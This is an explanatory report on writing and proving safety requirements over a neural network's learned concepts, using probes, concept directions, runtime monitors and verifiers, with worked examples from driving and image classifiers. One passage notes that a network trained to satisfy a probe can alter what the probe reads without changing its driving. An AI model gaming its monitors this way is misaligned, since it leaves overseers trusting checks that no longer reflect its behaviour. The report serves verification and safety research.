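# Safety requirements written over a neural network's learned concepts

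## What is a requirement over learned concepts, and why not write it over inputs?

A concept requirement is a safety requirement for a neural network in which at least one term stands for something the network has learned to represent, such as "stop sign", "wheels" or "deception". Engineers write it as a logical formula and read the learned term from the numbers the network computes internally. They can try to prove the formula in advance, use a *runtime monitor* to check it on each input or output while the system runs, or change the network so that it complies. The approach combines formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

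Some requirements are hard to write over a network's inputs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) show where the usual methods fail, using the example of a network that drives a car from camera images and must decelerate when a stop sign appears. The network's input is a grid of pixel values, so a formula over the input would have to describe, in pixel values, every stop sign the camera might film, in every position, shape, angle and colour. Anyone who could write that formula could use it as the detector and would not need a neural network. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) makes the same point about recognising cats and translating English into Hindi. People use deep learning for such tasks because nobody can define them mathematically.

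### What verifiers prove about inputs

To verify a network formally is to prove that it has some property for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the common form. A precondition P describes the inputs in question, a postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs, and the task is to decide whether

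for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)),

where f is the function that the network computes. Verifiers, the programs that do this work, search for a *counterexample*: an input that satisfies P although its output violates Q. Albarghouthi's smallest illustration has no network in it at all. A program adds 1 to x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property fails and 0.1 is a counterexample.

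If no counterexample exists, the verifier has to prove this for infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. Xie and colleagues describe two popular methods. A verifier can turn the network and the negated property into one set of constraints and show that no input satisfies them, or it can pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once. As an example of the second method, a toy network from Albarghouthi's book computes max(0, 2x + 1). For inputs between 0 and 1, 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, and taking the maximum with 0 doesn't change that range, so no output can exceed 3. On real networks, the computed ranges grow looser from layer to layer, and a verifier may fail to prove a property that holds. But it must be *sound*, meaning that any property it reports as proved is true, given its stated assumptions. These assumptions can matter because many verifiers model networks with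 exact real numbers, while deployed networks compute with rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that break a "proved" property on the rounded network.

Neural network verification has an annual competition, with one standard file format for networks and another for properties. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round.

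Most of this effort has gone into *local robustness*, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still lists as the most widely studied property. Choose an image x₀ that the network labels correctly, a way d of measuring the distance between images, and a small number ε. The network is robust at x₀ if, for every x,

d(x₀, x) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x₀).

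In Albarghouthi's example, x₀ is a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1. The property covers every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than 0.1. Proving it is useful because differences too small for people to notice can change the label a network assigns.

Yet the formula contains nothing about digits or stop signs, so a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it. The only information about the correct answer is the label a person gave x₀, and the proof covers only the images within ε of x₀. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. For example, a test image of a 1 is further from its nearest training image than an altered copy of that training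 image that the network classifies as an 8. Any neighbourhood wide enough to include the test image also includes the altered copy, so the property is false there and no verifier can prove it.

Widening the set to all possible inputs does not help much, because most combinations of pixels are noise, and a counterexample made of noise is of little use. Engineers care about the images that the network will meet in operation, but as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, nobody has a precise definition of that set.

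Requirements over inputs work where the inputs already mean something. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network and the oldest benchmark in the field, takes five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. Its designers required, for example, that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Each of these conditions can be written as an interval on a measured number, but no interval on a pixel corresponds to "stop sign". Several verification researchers, including Albarghouthi, hold that specification is harder than verification, which seems right for networks that process images or text.

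### Activations, probes and concept directions

Geng and colleagues conclude that specifications should build on what the network has learned, and theirs use patterns of active and inactive neurons. Concept requirements also build on what the network has learned, but they use only concepts that people can name.

For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called its *activation*, which the next layer takes as input. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) splits the network in two at one layer. The earlier layers form the *encoder*, which turns an image x into an activation z, and the later layers form the *head*, which turns z into an output, so the whole network computes f(x) = head(encoder(x)). Because the head receives only z, anything in the image that affects the output must also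 affect z.

For writing requirements, a *concept* is a property that people can name and that a network may represent internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses the word more broadly to include concepts that matter to a network but have no human description. Such concepts may well exist, but people can't write requirements about them.

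A *probe* is a small classifier trained to tell from activations whether a concept is present. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers: each one takes a reading at one place in the network and leaves the network as it was. To build a probe for "wheels", an engineer collects images with wheels and images without, runs them all through the encoder, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting activations. The network's own weights stay fixed. The finished probe multiplies each number in z by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and reports the concept as present when

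v · z + b > 0.

Training adjusts the probe's weights v and constant b to lower the average loss over the examples. For each example, the score s = v · z + b is converted to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the image has wheels. The loss is −log p if the image has wheels and −log(1 − p) if it has none. This loss is convex in v and b, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. If activations had only two numbers, a probe with v = (2, −1) and b = −1 would give the activation (1.5, 0.5) a score of 1.5 and predict wheels. It would give (0.5, 1) a score of −1 and predict none.

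The points where v · z + b = 0 form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the probe classifies everything on one side of it as having the concept. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, favour linear probes partly because this region, a half-space, has a simple shape. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the side where the concept is present. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named it the concept activation vector, and some of their experiments needed only 30 example images from a search engine. It is also called the *concept direction*, because the concept should grow stronger as an activation moves along it. Adding a multiple of v to z while the network runs, in order to change its output, is called *steering*.

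A linear classifier can do with activations what it cannot do with pixels because training puts the information in the pixels into a form that a simple classifier can use. No layer can add information about the image that the pixels did not contain. Alain and Bengio placed linear classifiers, called probes, along the image classifier ResNet-50 to predict the class of each image. Across six consecutive blocks of layers with 1,024 channels each, the probes' error fell from 77% to 51%, and it kept falling towards the output.

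All this assumes that the concept lies along a direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version is false, because some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but each holds only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

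Whether a probe finds a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and then probed it for the colour of the stones. Linear probes for "white" and "black" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Barez and colleagues judge the hypothesis that networks represent concepts linearly to be a useful approximation that holds in some settings. When a probe fails, the network may still have the concept, but represent it nonlinearly or under a different definition.

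### The three parts of a concept requirement

Mangal and colleagues give the definition that fits best here. Their example is a classifier that sorts images into cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks, and one of their requirements is

predict(truck) implies wheels > ears.

The requirement is that whenever the network labels an image a truck, the concept "wheels" should be stronger in that image than the concept "ears". The paper describes this as predicting "truck" for the right reasons. Three things must be specified before the requirement can be true or false.

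A requirement over learned concepts has three parts. The *concept map* is a function that gives each concept a numerical strength for each input. With linear probes, the strength of "wheels" in an image x is v · z + b, where z is the image's activation. Other maps are possible; Xie and colleagues, for instance, train a separate network to recognise stop signs. The *logical formula* combines comparisons of concept strengths and conditions on the output, using "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The *scope* is the set of inputs or activations for which the requirement is claimed to hold. It may be every possible image, a region around one image, or a finite set of test images. For a finite set, proving the requirement only involves running the network on each image. A network satisfies the requirement, relative to a map and a scope, if the formula is true for every member of the scope.

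The requirement depends on the map, which is easy to overlook. Retraining the "wheels" probe on different photographs changes the requirement, even though the formula stays the same.

A requirement of this kind can catch failures that a robustness check misses. Dankworth and Schwalbe consider the rule that a sign which is not octagonal is not a stop sign. Someone might alter an image slightly so that the network still outputs "stop sign" but the octagon probe no longer detects an octagon. Local robustness still holds because the label has not changed, but the rule is broken. They also show that a broken rule can have more than one explanation. In a counterexample to "red and octagonal implies stop sign", the network may have failed to recognise a real stop sign, or the alteration may have turned the sign grey and the probe for "red" may be wrongly detecting red.

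There is also a practical obstacle, because the standard format for properties cannot refer to neurons inside the network, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Dankworth and Schwalbe get around this by attaching each probe to the network as an additional output, which lets ordinary tools work with the concept.

### Four claims between the formula and the road

Suppose a verifier reports that a network satisfies the rule "if the stop-sign probe reports a sign, the network decelerates". People want to conclude that the car will slow down for stop signs, but that conclusion requires four further claims.

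1. The formula is proved for this network, this concept map and this scope. That is what a sound verifier delivers, and all that it delivers.

2. The map matches the human concept. *Concept alignment* is the degree to which a probe detects the intended concept and not something correlated with it, such as red objects at the roadside. In this rule the dangerous error is a miss. If a sign is in view and the probe does not report it, the "if" part is false, the implication counts as true, and the car can drive on without violating anything. In the truck rule the danger runs the other way, since a "wheels" probe that responds too readily makes the requirement too easy to satisfy.

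3. The network uses the concept. *Causal use* is the condition that changing the concept's representation changes what the network does. A probe might read "stop sign" from numbers that the head ignores, while the head brakes for road junctions, where stop signs usually stand. With a perfect probe and a scope that took in every scene on every road, the first two claims would suffice for the stop-sign rule. Without those, the engineer needs some reason to expect that the car will still brake for a sign in a scene outside the scope, and causal use is such a reason. For a rule about right reasons, like the one about trucks, causal use is the very thing in question.

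4. All of this survives later optimization. Developers go on training and steering a network after someone has fitted the probes, and sometimes they do so in order to make it satisfy the requirement. Each change to the encoder can move the activations away from those on which the probe learned its boundary. If the training objective rewards a good reading from the probe, the network can also earn the reward by altering what the probe reads, with no change in how the car drives.

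## How can a trained classifier stand in for a phrase such as "the road bends right"?

In the rule "never steer hard left when the road bends right", "hard left" can be written as an inequality because steering is a number that the network outputs. But "the road bends right" describes the camera image, and nobody can write it as a condition on pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced this phrase with a trained classifier and tried to prove the rule for a network developed by Audi. That network takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. It is a backup for a conventional system that first detects objects and lane markings.

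### A probe in place of the phrase

The encoder here includes all but the last few layers. Engineers train a small neural network on the encoder's activations to recognise right bends, using images that people have labelled. Cheng and colleagues call this small network an "input property characterizer" and require it to classify every training image correctly. In this report's terms, it is a probe, though not necessarily a linear one.

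Call the probe h, and let ψ be the dangerous outputs, described by linear inequalities such as "the steering angle is beyond this limit on the left". The network is safe if no image of a right bend leads to an output in ψ. To make this checkable, Cheng and colleagues replace "image of a right bend" with "image for which h reports 1". The replacement is valid under an assumption they call perfect generalization:

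for every x, h(encoder(x)) = 1 if and only if x shows a road that bends right.

A perfect score on the training images does not imply that this assumption holds, since a probe can achieve that score by detecting something that usually accompanies right bends. The assumption also covers every possible array of pixels, including noise, where there is no correct answer about which way the road bends.

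### Why it is enough to check the last layers

The encoder is the expensive part to verify, because it has many layers and its input can have millions of pixels. A short lemma lets the verifier leave it out. Let S be a set that contains the activation of every possible image, and suppose the verifier shows that

no z in S has both h(z) = 1 and head(z) in ψ.

Then no image that the probe classifies as a right bend can make the network steer hard left. Such an image x affects the output only through its activation encoder(x), which belongs to S, and the verifier has shown that no activation in S makes the network steer hard left.

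The simplest choice of S is the set of all lists of numbers of the right length. The lemma holds for it, but the verifier then has to deal with activations that no image could produce, and a single bad one blocks the proof. A smaller S makes a proof more likely. Engineers could compute one by passing the whole range of pixel values through the encoder, but Cheng and colleagues report that this always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

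### The monitored envelope

They built S from the training data instead. For each neuron in the chosen layer, they recorded the smallest and largest values it took on the training images. In their illustration, a neuron whose values include −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.6 gets the interval from −0.1 to 0.6. The intervals together form an envelope, and the proof covers only activations inside it.

The proof applies only to images whose activations lie inside the envelope, and a new image's activations may fall outside it. While the car drives, a runtime monitor compares each activation with the envelope and warns when a value is outside. The proof does not cover that image, so the engineers have to decide separately what the car should do.

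Intervals alone were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose that two neighbouring neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1 on any training image. The intervals allow the activation (0, 1), which is unlike any seen in training, but the limit on the difference rules it out. The extra check takes one subtraction per pair of neighbours, which is little enough computation to run on every image.

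A warning from such a monitor is more informative than silence. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), which applied the idea to patterns of neuron activity, points out that an alarm is always genuine because the pattern did not occur in training. Likewise, a value outside the envelope did not occur in training. But the envelope also contains combinations of values that never occurred in training, and an unusual image can have an ordinary activation. The monitor also doesn't check whether the probe is correct. When the probe misses a right bend, the image's activation may still lie well inside the envelope.

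Geng and colleagues' specifications consist of such patterns, and the ones they verified covered 84% of the MNIST digits. Cheng and colleagues use the envelope only to limit the scope of a rule about bends.

### What they could and could not prove

The last layers of the Audi network are simple enough for exact methods. Cheng and colleagues translated the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent whether each neuron is on or off, so the analysis does not lose precision from layer to layer. The training images show one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and from different lanes.

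They proved, given the envelope and a perfect probe, that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right, a property that only a gross error would violate. They could not prove the stronger property that it never suggests steering straight ahead there. They suspect a limitation of the network itself, which may be right, but the failed proof does not establish it. If an exact solver finishes without a proof, it has found an activation in the envelope that the probe classifies as a right bend and that leads to straight steering, but there may be no image that produces it. The rule may also be too strict, since a slight bend calls for almost straight steering.

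Cheng and colleagues never got as far as a proof for some concepts. Their probe for traffic in adjacent lanes, for example, did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network, as it computes its output, discards information the output does not depend on. If so, the probe's failure implies that this network's output does not depend on cars in the next lane. They suggest that it should then be possible to construct a counterexample by collecting more images or altering existing ones.

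But one failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, and engineers could also try an earlier layer. Dankworth and Schwalbe note that simple visual concepts may appear mainly in early layers and fade later, and they let each concept have its own layer. The drawback of using an earlier layer is that the verifier must then analyse every layer from that one to the output.

### How many right bends does the proof miss?

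Cheng and colleagues do not expect perfect probes in practice. They divide all inputs into four groups, by whether the image shows a right bend and whether the probe classifies it as one. In this table, the Greek letters are shares of all inputs, and the numbers are an invented example in which 10% of inputs show right bends.

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reports a right bend | α = 9.5% | β |
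| Probe reports none | γ = 0.5% | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the top row. The dangerous group is γ, the right bends that the probe misses, because the rule should apply to them but the proof does not cover them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proof gives a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, which is 99.5% in the example, provided that the network behaves safely on any right bends in the training data that the probe missed. Engineers can check this condition by running the network on those images.

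The 99.5% figure can mislead because it is a share of all inputs, not of right bends. Right bends make up only 10% of inputs, so a γ of 0.5% means that the probe misses 5% of them (0.5/10), and the proof does not cover those. A probe that never reported a right bend would have a γ of 10% and would still give a "guarantee" of 90%, even though the proof would cover no right bends. If right bends were 1% of inputs, the same probe would give 99%. The share of right bends that the probe misses, γ/(α + γ), is more useful.

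The 5% share is an upper limit on the harm, since the network may well steer correctly on a bend that the probe misses. But it is also an average that engineers have to estimate from labelled images they did not use for training, and it holds only for driving conditions like those in the sample. If the misses are concentrated in snow or darkness, the share on a snowy night could be far above 5%.

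The false alarms in β do not weaken a proof, because they only add images on which the network must obey the rule, but they can prevent one. If the probe mistakes some sharp left bends for right bends, the verifier will report hard left steering there as a violation, even though the car should steer that way.

### A separate network that reads the image

Xie and colleagues use a separate stop-sign detector that reads the raw image, not the tested network's activations. They call such a detector a *specification network*, and advise training it on different data from the tested network, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They imagine companies publishing such networks, and regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV supplying them as references.

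Their language for requirements is called NESAL, short for Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. A requirement consists of a precondition on the inputs, a list of networks to run and a postcondition on the results. With f as the driving network and g as the stop-sign detector, the stop-sign rule is

{x₁ = x₂}

y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)

{y₂ = yes implies y₁ = decelerate}.

The precondition ensures that both networks receive the same image. The format can also exclude noise. Xie and colleagues add another specification network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. Because autoencoders usually reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, they apply the rule only to images that the autoencoder reconstructs to within a distance ε.

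Xie and colleagues check a requirement by translating every neuron of every network into a constraint. For a neuron that computes max(0, Y), where Y is the weighted sum of its inputs, the constraint sets its value to 0 if Y ≤ 0 and to Y otherwise. A solver then searches for an image that satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition. The solver handles the specification network's neurons like any others, so the researchers could build their checker on Marabou, an existing verifier, mainly by extending its input language to accept several networks.

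They ran 2,200 verification tasks on very small networks. Those for traffic signs read images of 16 by 16 pixels, and in the simplest task the tested network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons. Three kinds of rule gave these results:

- "If the specification network recognises class c, the tested network outputs c." The checker proved this for every traffic-sign network. On MNIST digits it found counterexamples, apart from one task that ran out of time after 30 minutes.
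- "On familiar images, the tested network is confident in its answer." The checker found counterexamples in every task, on signs and digits alike.
- "Two networks with different architectures compute nearly the same outputs." Again it found counterexamples in every task.

Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to obey any of these rules, so many counterexamples were to be expected. They believe the proofs for traffic signs succeeded because of the low resolution. Such a proof also needs to be accompanied by the specification network's measured accuracy, because a specification network that never recognised class c would satisfy the rule too. The autoencoder helped with noise. When Xie and colleagues checked the confidence rule on digits without it, none of the counterexamples they examined looked close to a real digit, while the examples they show with it look much more like digits.

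### Independence or access

A probe depends on the same encoder as the network it checks. Suppose snow covers the lane markings and the encoder gives a right bend the same activation as a straight road. The probe then detects no bend, the head steers straight, and the rule holds. No requirement over activations can catch this error, because images with the same activation get the same probe reading and the same steering output. A specification network trained on other data might still recognise the bend, so its independence is valuable for checking whether the car will behave correctly on the road.

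The specification network can still be wrong, however. The solver searches for any image on which the two networks disagree in the forbidden way, so it will find the specification network's mistakes as readily as the tested network's. Because the counterexample is an image, a person can look at it and judge which network was wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' approach, a counterexample is a list of activation values that may not correspond to any image.

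Access to the activations greatly reduces the computation needed for verification. Cheng and colleagues could analyse a real driving network because they needed only its last layers, while Xie and colleagues had to analyse two complete networks from the pixels up, and kept both tiny. A probe on the activations also lets engineers identify cases where the network steers left even though the information that the road bends right was available inside it. A separate detector cannot distinguish these from cases where the network never detected the bend. Engineers need the probe for rules about whether the network acts for the right reasons, such as "trucks have wheels". For a rule about what the car does, the specification network seems the better standard if it is accurate enough and the networks are small enough to verify.

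### Rules that are partly true

The checks described so far give a yes-or-no result. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that NESAL does not measure how badly a network violates a rule. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) measure this by giving each rule a truth value between 0 and 1.

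Schwalbe and colleagues' main rule is that heads and limbs belong to a person. They test it on networks that draw boxes around people in photographs. These detectors output "person" but not "arm" or "eye", so the researchers train linear probes for five body parts. They apply each probe at every position of a layer's activation to map where the body part appears in the image. At each pixel, the rule is "a implies b", where a is the strength of "body part" according to the probes and b is the strength of "person" according to the detector's boxes.

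Fuzzy logic extends "and", "or", "not" and "implies" to values between 0 and 1. The table shows the rule's truth value at two example pixels under three standard versions of fuzzy logic and under ordinary logic with a threshold of 0.5.

| Logic | a and b | a implies b | Rule at a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | Rule at a = 0.55, b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
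| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Product | a · b | 1 − a + a · b | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary | both at least 0.5 | a below 0.5 or b at least 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At the first pixel there is almost certainly an arm and probably no detected person, and every version gives the rule a low truth value. At the second pixel both readings are close to the threshold. Under ordinary logic this is also a complete violation, but the Łukasiewicz version gives 0.90. A runtime monitor raises an alarm where the truth value is low enough, which should reveal people the detector missed. The truth values are only meaningful if the probes are calibrated, so that readings of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time.

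Schwalbe and colleagues tried this on two widely used detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, to measure how well the truth value separates faulty images from sound ones. The best results were 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet. Results for single pixels were better, at 0.83 and 0.85. One simple rule can therefore find errors, but it is weak at detecting which whole images are faulty.

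Fuzzy logic itself raised the area for whole images only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63 on Mask R-CNN and from 0.67 to 0.70 on EfficientDet. It helped much more when the alarm threshold stayed at its default of 0.5, raising the F1 score on EfficientDet from 0.42 to 0.59. The F1 score combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct. With the best threshold for each logic, the F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.76. Fuzzy truth values therefore help mainly when engineers have no data for tuning the threshold.

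The probes are a likely weak point. Schwalbe and colleagues compared the area each probe marked with the true area of the body part, dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area they covered. At the default threshold, this ratio ranged from 0.06 for ankles in EfficientDet to 0.42 for eyes in Mask R-CNN. They also caution that a broken rule is not always an error, and that rules about anatomy can carry human bias. Inspecting the images with the lowest truth values was still useful, showing, for example, that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered.

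This method evaluates the rule on one image at a time, so it proves nothing about unseen images. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, treats it as one piece of evidence within a larger safety argument for automated driving, where the standard ISO 26262 applies.

### What has followed

All three proposals are early work, and later researchers have extended them in different directions. Mangal and colleagues compare the strengths of several named concepts within one rule, which requires a different kind of proof. Dankworth and Schwalbe use the fact that fuzzy truth values mostly change smoothly with the network's outputs, so an attacker or tester can follow the gradient and alter an image step by step until the rule fails. Their position paper contains no experiments yet. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*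 (2025), which lists Xie and colleagues among its predecessors, combines networks and logical constraints into a single structure that standard verifiers can process. In one of its examples, two networks read the same dashcam image.

In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues noted that VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, could not describe several networks at once. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) allows this and also lets a property refer to values inside a network. Engineers can now use the standard format to write rules that use either a probe on a hidden layer or a separate specification network, although each verifier still has to support the new features.

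The closest successor to the Audi work is *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025). The researchers trained an autoencoder to compress each image from a driving simulator into eight numbers. They took the points that belong to rightward steering, formed the smallest convex region around them and enlarged it slightly. They then connected the autoencoder's decoder, which turns eight numbers back into an image, to the steering network, so that a verifier could check whether every point in the region leads to rightward steering. For two steering networks, the verifier proved this rule and four similar ones in less than a second each. Some proofs failed when the researchers added images with altered brightness or motion blur. One network, based on ResNet18, no longer satisfied the right-steering rule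 when brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original.

These proofs cover only images that the decoder can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang also define the region by the images on which the network itself steers right, not by the shape of the road. If the network wrongly steers left on a right bend, that image counts towards the left-steering region, where the rule requires steering left. The human labels used by Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem.

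## How is such a requirement proved, and how many inputs does the proof cover?

The rule about right bends uses one concept, while the truck rule, "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears", compares two. Mangal and colleagues wrote the truck rule in a small language called Conspec and worked out how to check such rules on ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

### Two basic statements

Conspec has only two kinds of basic statement. The statement predict(c) is true of an image if the network labels the image c. The *strength predicate*, con₁ > con₂, is true if the concept map gives the first concept a higher number than the second. Engineers combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and can express "A implies B" as "not A, or B".

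To state that an image contains wheels, Mangal and colleagues require "wheels" to be stronger than every other concept on a list. The list usually includes only concepts that are irrelevant to the image, because a list of every concept can make a rule impossible to break. For example, one of their rules is that an image with the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but without "ears" should get the label "truck" or "car". If the list included every concept, "metallic" and "wheels" would each have to be stronger than the other. No image could meet both conditions, so every network would satisfy the rule.

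### Concept directions from captions

Training a probe takes labelled images for each concept. Mangal and colleagues avoid this work by using CLIP, a model from OpenAI with one encoder for images and another for text. Both encoders produce vectors of 512 numbers. CLIP learned from images with captions, and its training pushed the vector for each image towards the vector for its caption. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

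cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

To find the direction for "metallic", the researchers insert the word into dozens of caption templates, run the captions through CLIP's text encoder and average the results to get a vector q. ResNet18's activations lie in a different space from q, so the researchers fit an affine map into CLIP's space, r(w) = Mw + d, where w is a ResNet18 activation, M is a matrix and d is a vector. They choose M and d so that, over the training images, r(w) is as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The strength of the concept in an image is then cos(r(w), q).

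If q₁ and q₂ are the directions for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1, then "wheels > ears" means that

(q₁ − q₂) · (Mw + d) > 0.

Both cosines are divided by the length of r(w), so it cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the numbers in w plus a constant. Each strength predicate is therefore a linear probe whose weights come from captions instead of labelled images. The length cancels only when a rule compares two cosines. In a rule such as "the cosine for wheels exceeds 0.3", the length would remain, and the condition would no longer be linear.

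On test images, the affine map had an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. This overall figure does not measure how well the map preserves any one concept. Mangal and colleagues also checked how often the expected comparisons between concepts hold on test images. For trucks, they held on a consistently high share of images, except for comparisons involving the concept "text". This is a weak test of whether the "wheels" direction represents wheels, because a direction that detected trucks in general would also pass.

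The map is imperfect. In one example, ResNet18 labels a photograph of a plane "ship" and CLIP labels it "plane". When the researchers map ResNet18's activation into CLIP's space and classify it there, the label is "ship". This is partly reassuring for checking ResNet18, because the mapped activation keeps ResNet18's mistake and does not simply reproduce CLIP's label. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, use such cases to locate errors. If CLIP labels an image correctly but the mapped activation gets the wrong label, they blame ResNet18's encoder. If the mapped activation gets the right label but ResNet18 is still wrong, they blame the head. They attribute about 40% of misclassifications to the encoder and 60% to the head.

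### Why the head is enough

Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that removes the encoder from the problem. For a rule e and a set of images B,

the network satisfies e on B if and only if the head satisfies e on encoder(B),

where encoder(B) is the set of activations that the images in B produce. The proof starts from the two basic statements. The label depends on an image only through its activation, and so do the concept strengths. Each basic statement therefore has the same truth value for an image as for its activation. Combining statements with "and", "or" and "not" preserves this, so it holds for every rule in the language. CLIP's image encoder drops out as well, because the affine map takes its place.

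Cheng and colleagues' lemma shows only that the rule holds for the images if it holds on a set containing all their activations. The theorem also gives the converse, but only if the set contains exactly the activations that the images in B produce, and nobody knows how to describe that set for an interesting B. In practice, Mangal and colleagues choose a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each number in the activation, and a proof covers the images whose activations lie inside it.

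The proof is still relative to the concept map, so Mangal and colleagues limit it to concepts that CLIP represents well.

### A search for the worst violation

ResNet18's head is a single linear layer, so the whole check is linear. For the truck rule, a solver looks for an activation w that meets three conditions:

1. Every number in w lies within the limits of the box.
2. The score for "truck" is at least as high as the score for each of the other labels.
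3. "Ears" beats "wheels" by at least ε, that is, q₂ · (Mw + d) ≥ q₁ · (Mw + d) + ε.

The solver makes ε as large as it can. If the largest possible ε is negative, "wheels" is stronger than "ears" at every point in the box where the network predicts "truck", which proves the rule. If it is positive, w is the worst counterexample. Problems of this form are called linear programs, and each of these took at most a few seconds to solve.

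Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose an activation has two numbers, w₁ and w₂, each between 0 and 1, and leave out the affine map. The network predicts "truck" when w₁ ≥ w₂. The direction for "wheels" is (1, 0) and the direction for "ears" is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. "Ears" then beats "wheels" by

ε = (0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂) − w₁ = 0.8w₂ − 0.4w₁.

To maximize the violation ε, the solver raises w₂ and lowers w₁, but w₁ cannot fall below w₂ or the network would stop predicting "truck". The worst case therefore has w₁ = w₂, where ε = 0.4w₁. This is largest at (1, 1), where the rule fails with a violation of 0.4.

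If the scope is restricted to activations with w₁ between 0.6 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 0.2, the worst point is the corner (0.6, 0.2). There ε = 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08, so the rule holds throughout this box. But the box contains only 16% of the area where the network predicts "truck", while the rule holds on half of that area, the triangle where w₁ > 2w₂. No box inside this triangle can fill more than half of it.

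A box drawn around real data also contains combinations of activations that don't occur in the data, and the rule can fail on them. Suppose two truck images have the activations (0.3, 0.1) and (1, 0.4), which both satisfy the rule. The smallest box containing them also contains (0.4, 0.4), where the first number is close to the first image's and the second number is the same as the second image's. The network predicts "truck" there, but the rule fails by 0.16. With 512 numbers instead of two, a box contains far more of these combinations.

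The size of a violation, ε, depends on the length of the vector as well as on how much more closely it matches the wrong concept than the right one. Cancelling that length made the problem linear, but it also made ε equal to the difference in cosines multiplied by the length. At (1, 1), the two cosines are 0.99 and 0.71, a difference of 0.28, yet ε is 0.4.

### What the proofs covered

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. People have labelled the photographs for 18 attributes, such as "wheels", "hairy" and "metallic", which served as the concepts. A concept counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons that should hold for a truck. The ten classes together have 522 comparisons, and the researchers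 tried to prove only those that held on more than 95% of the training images.

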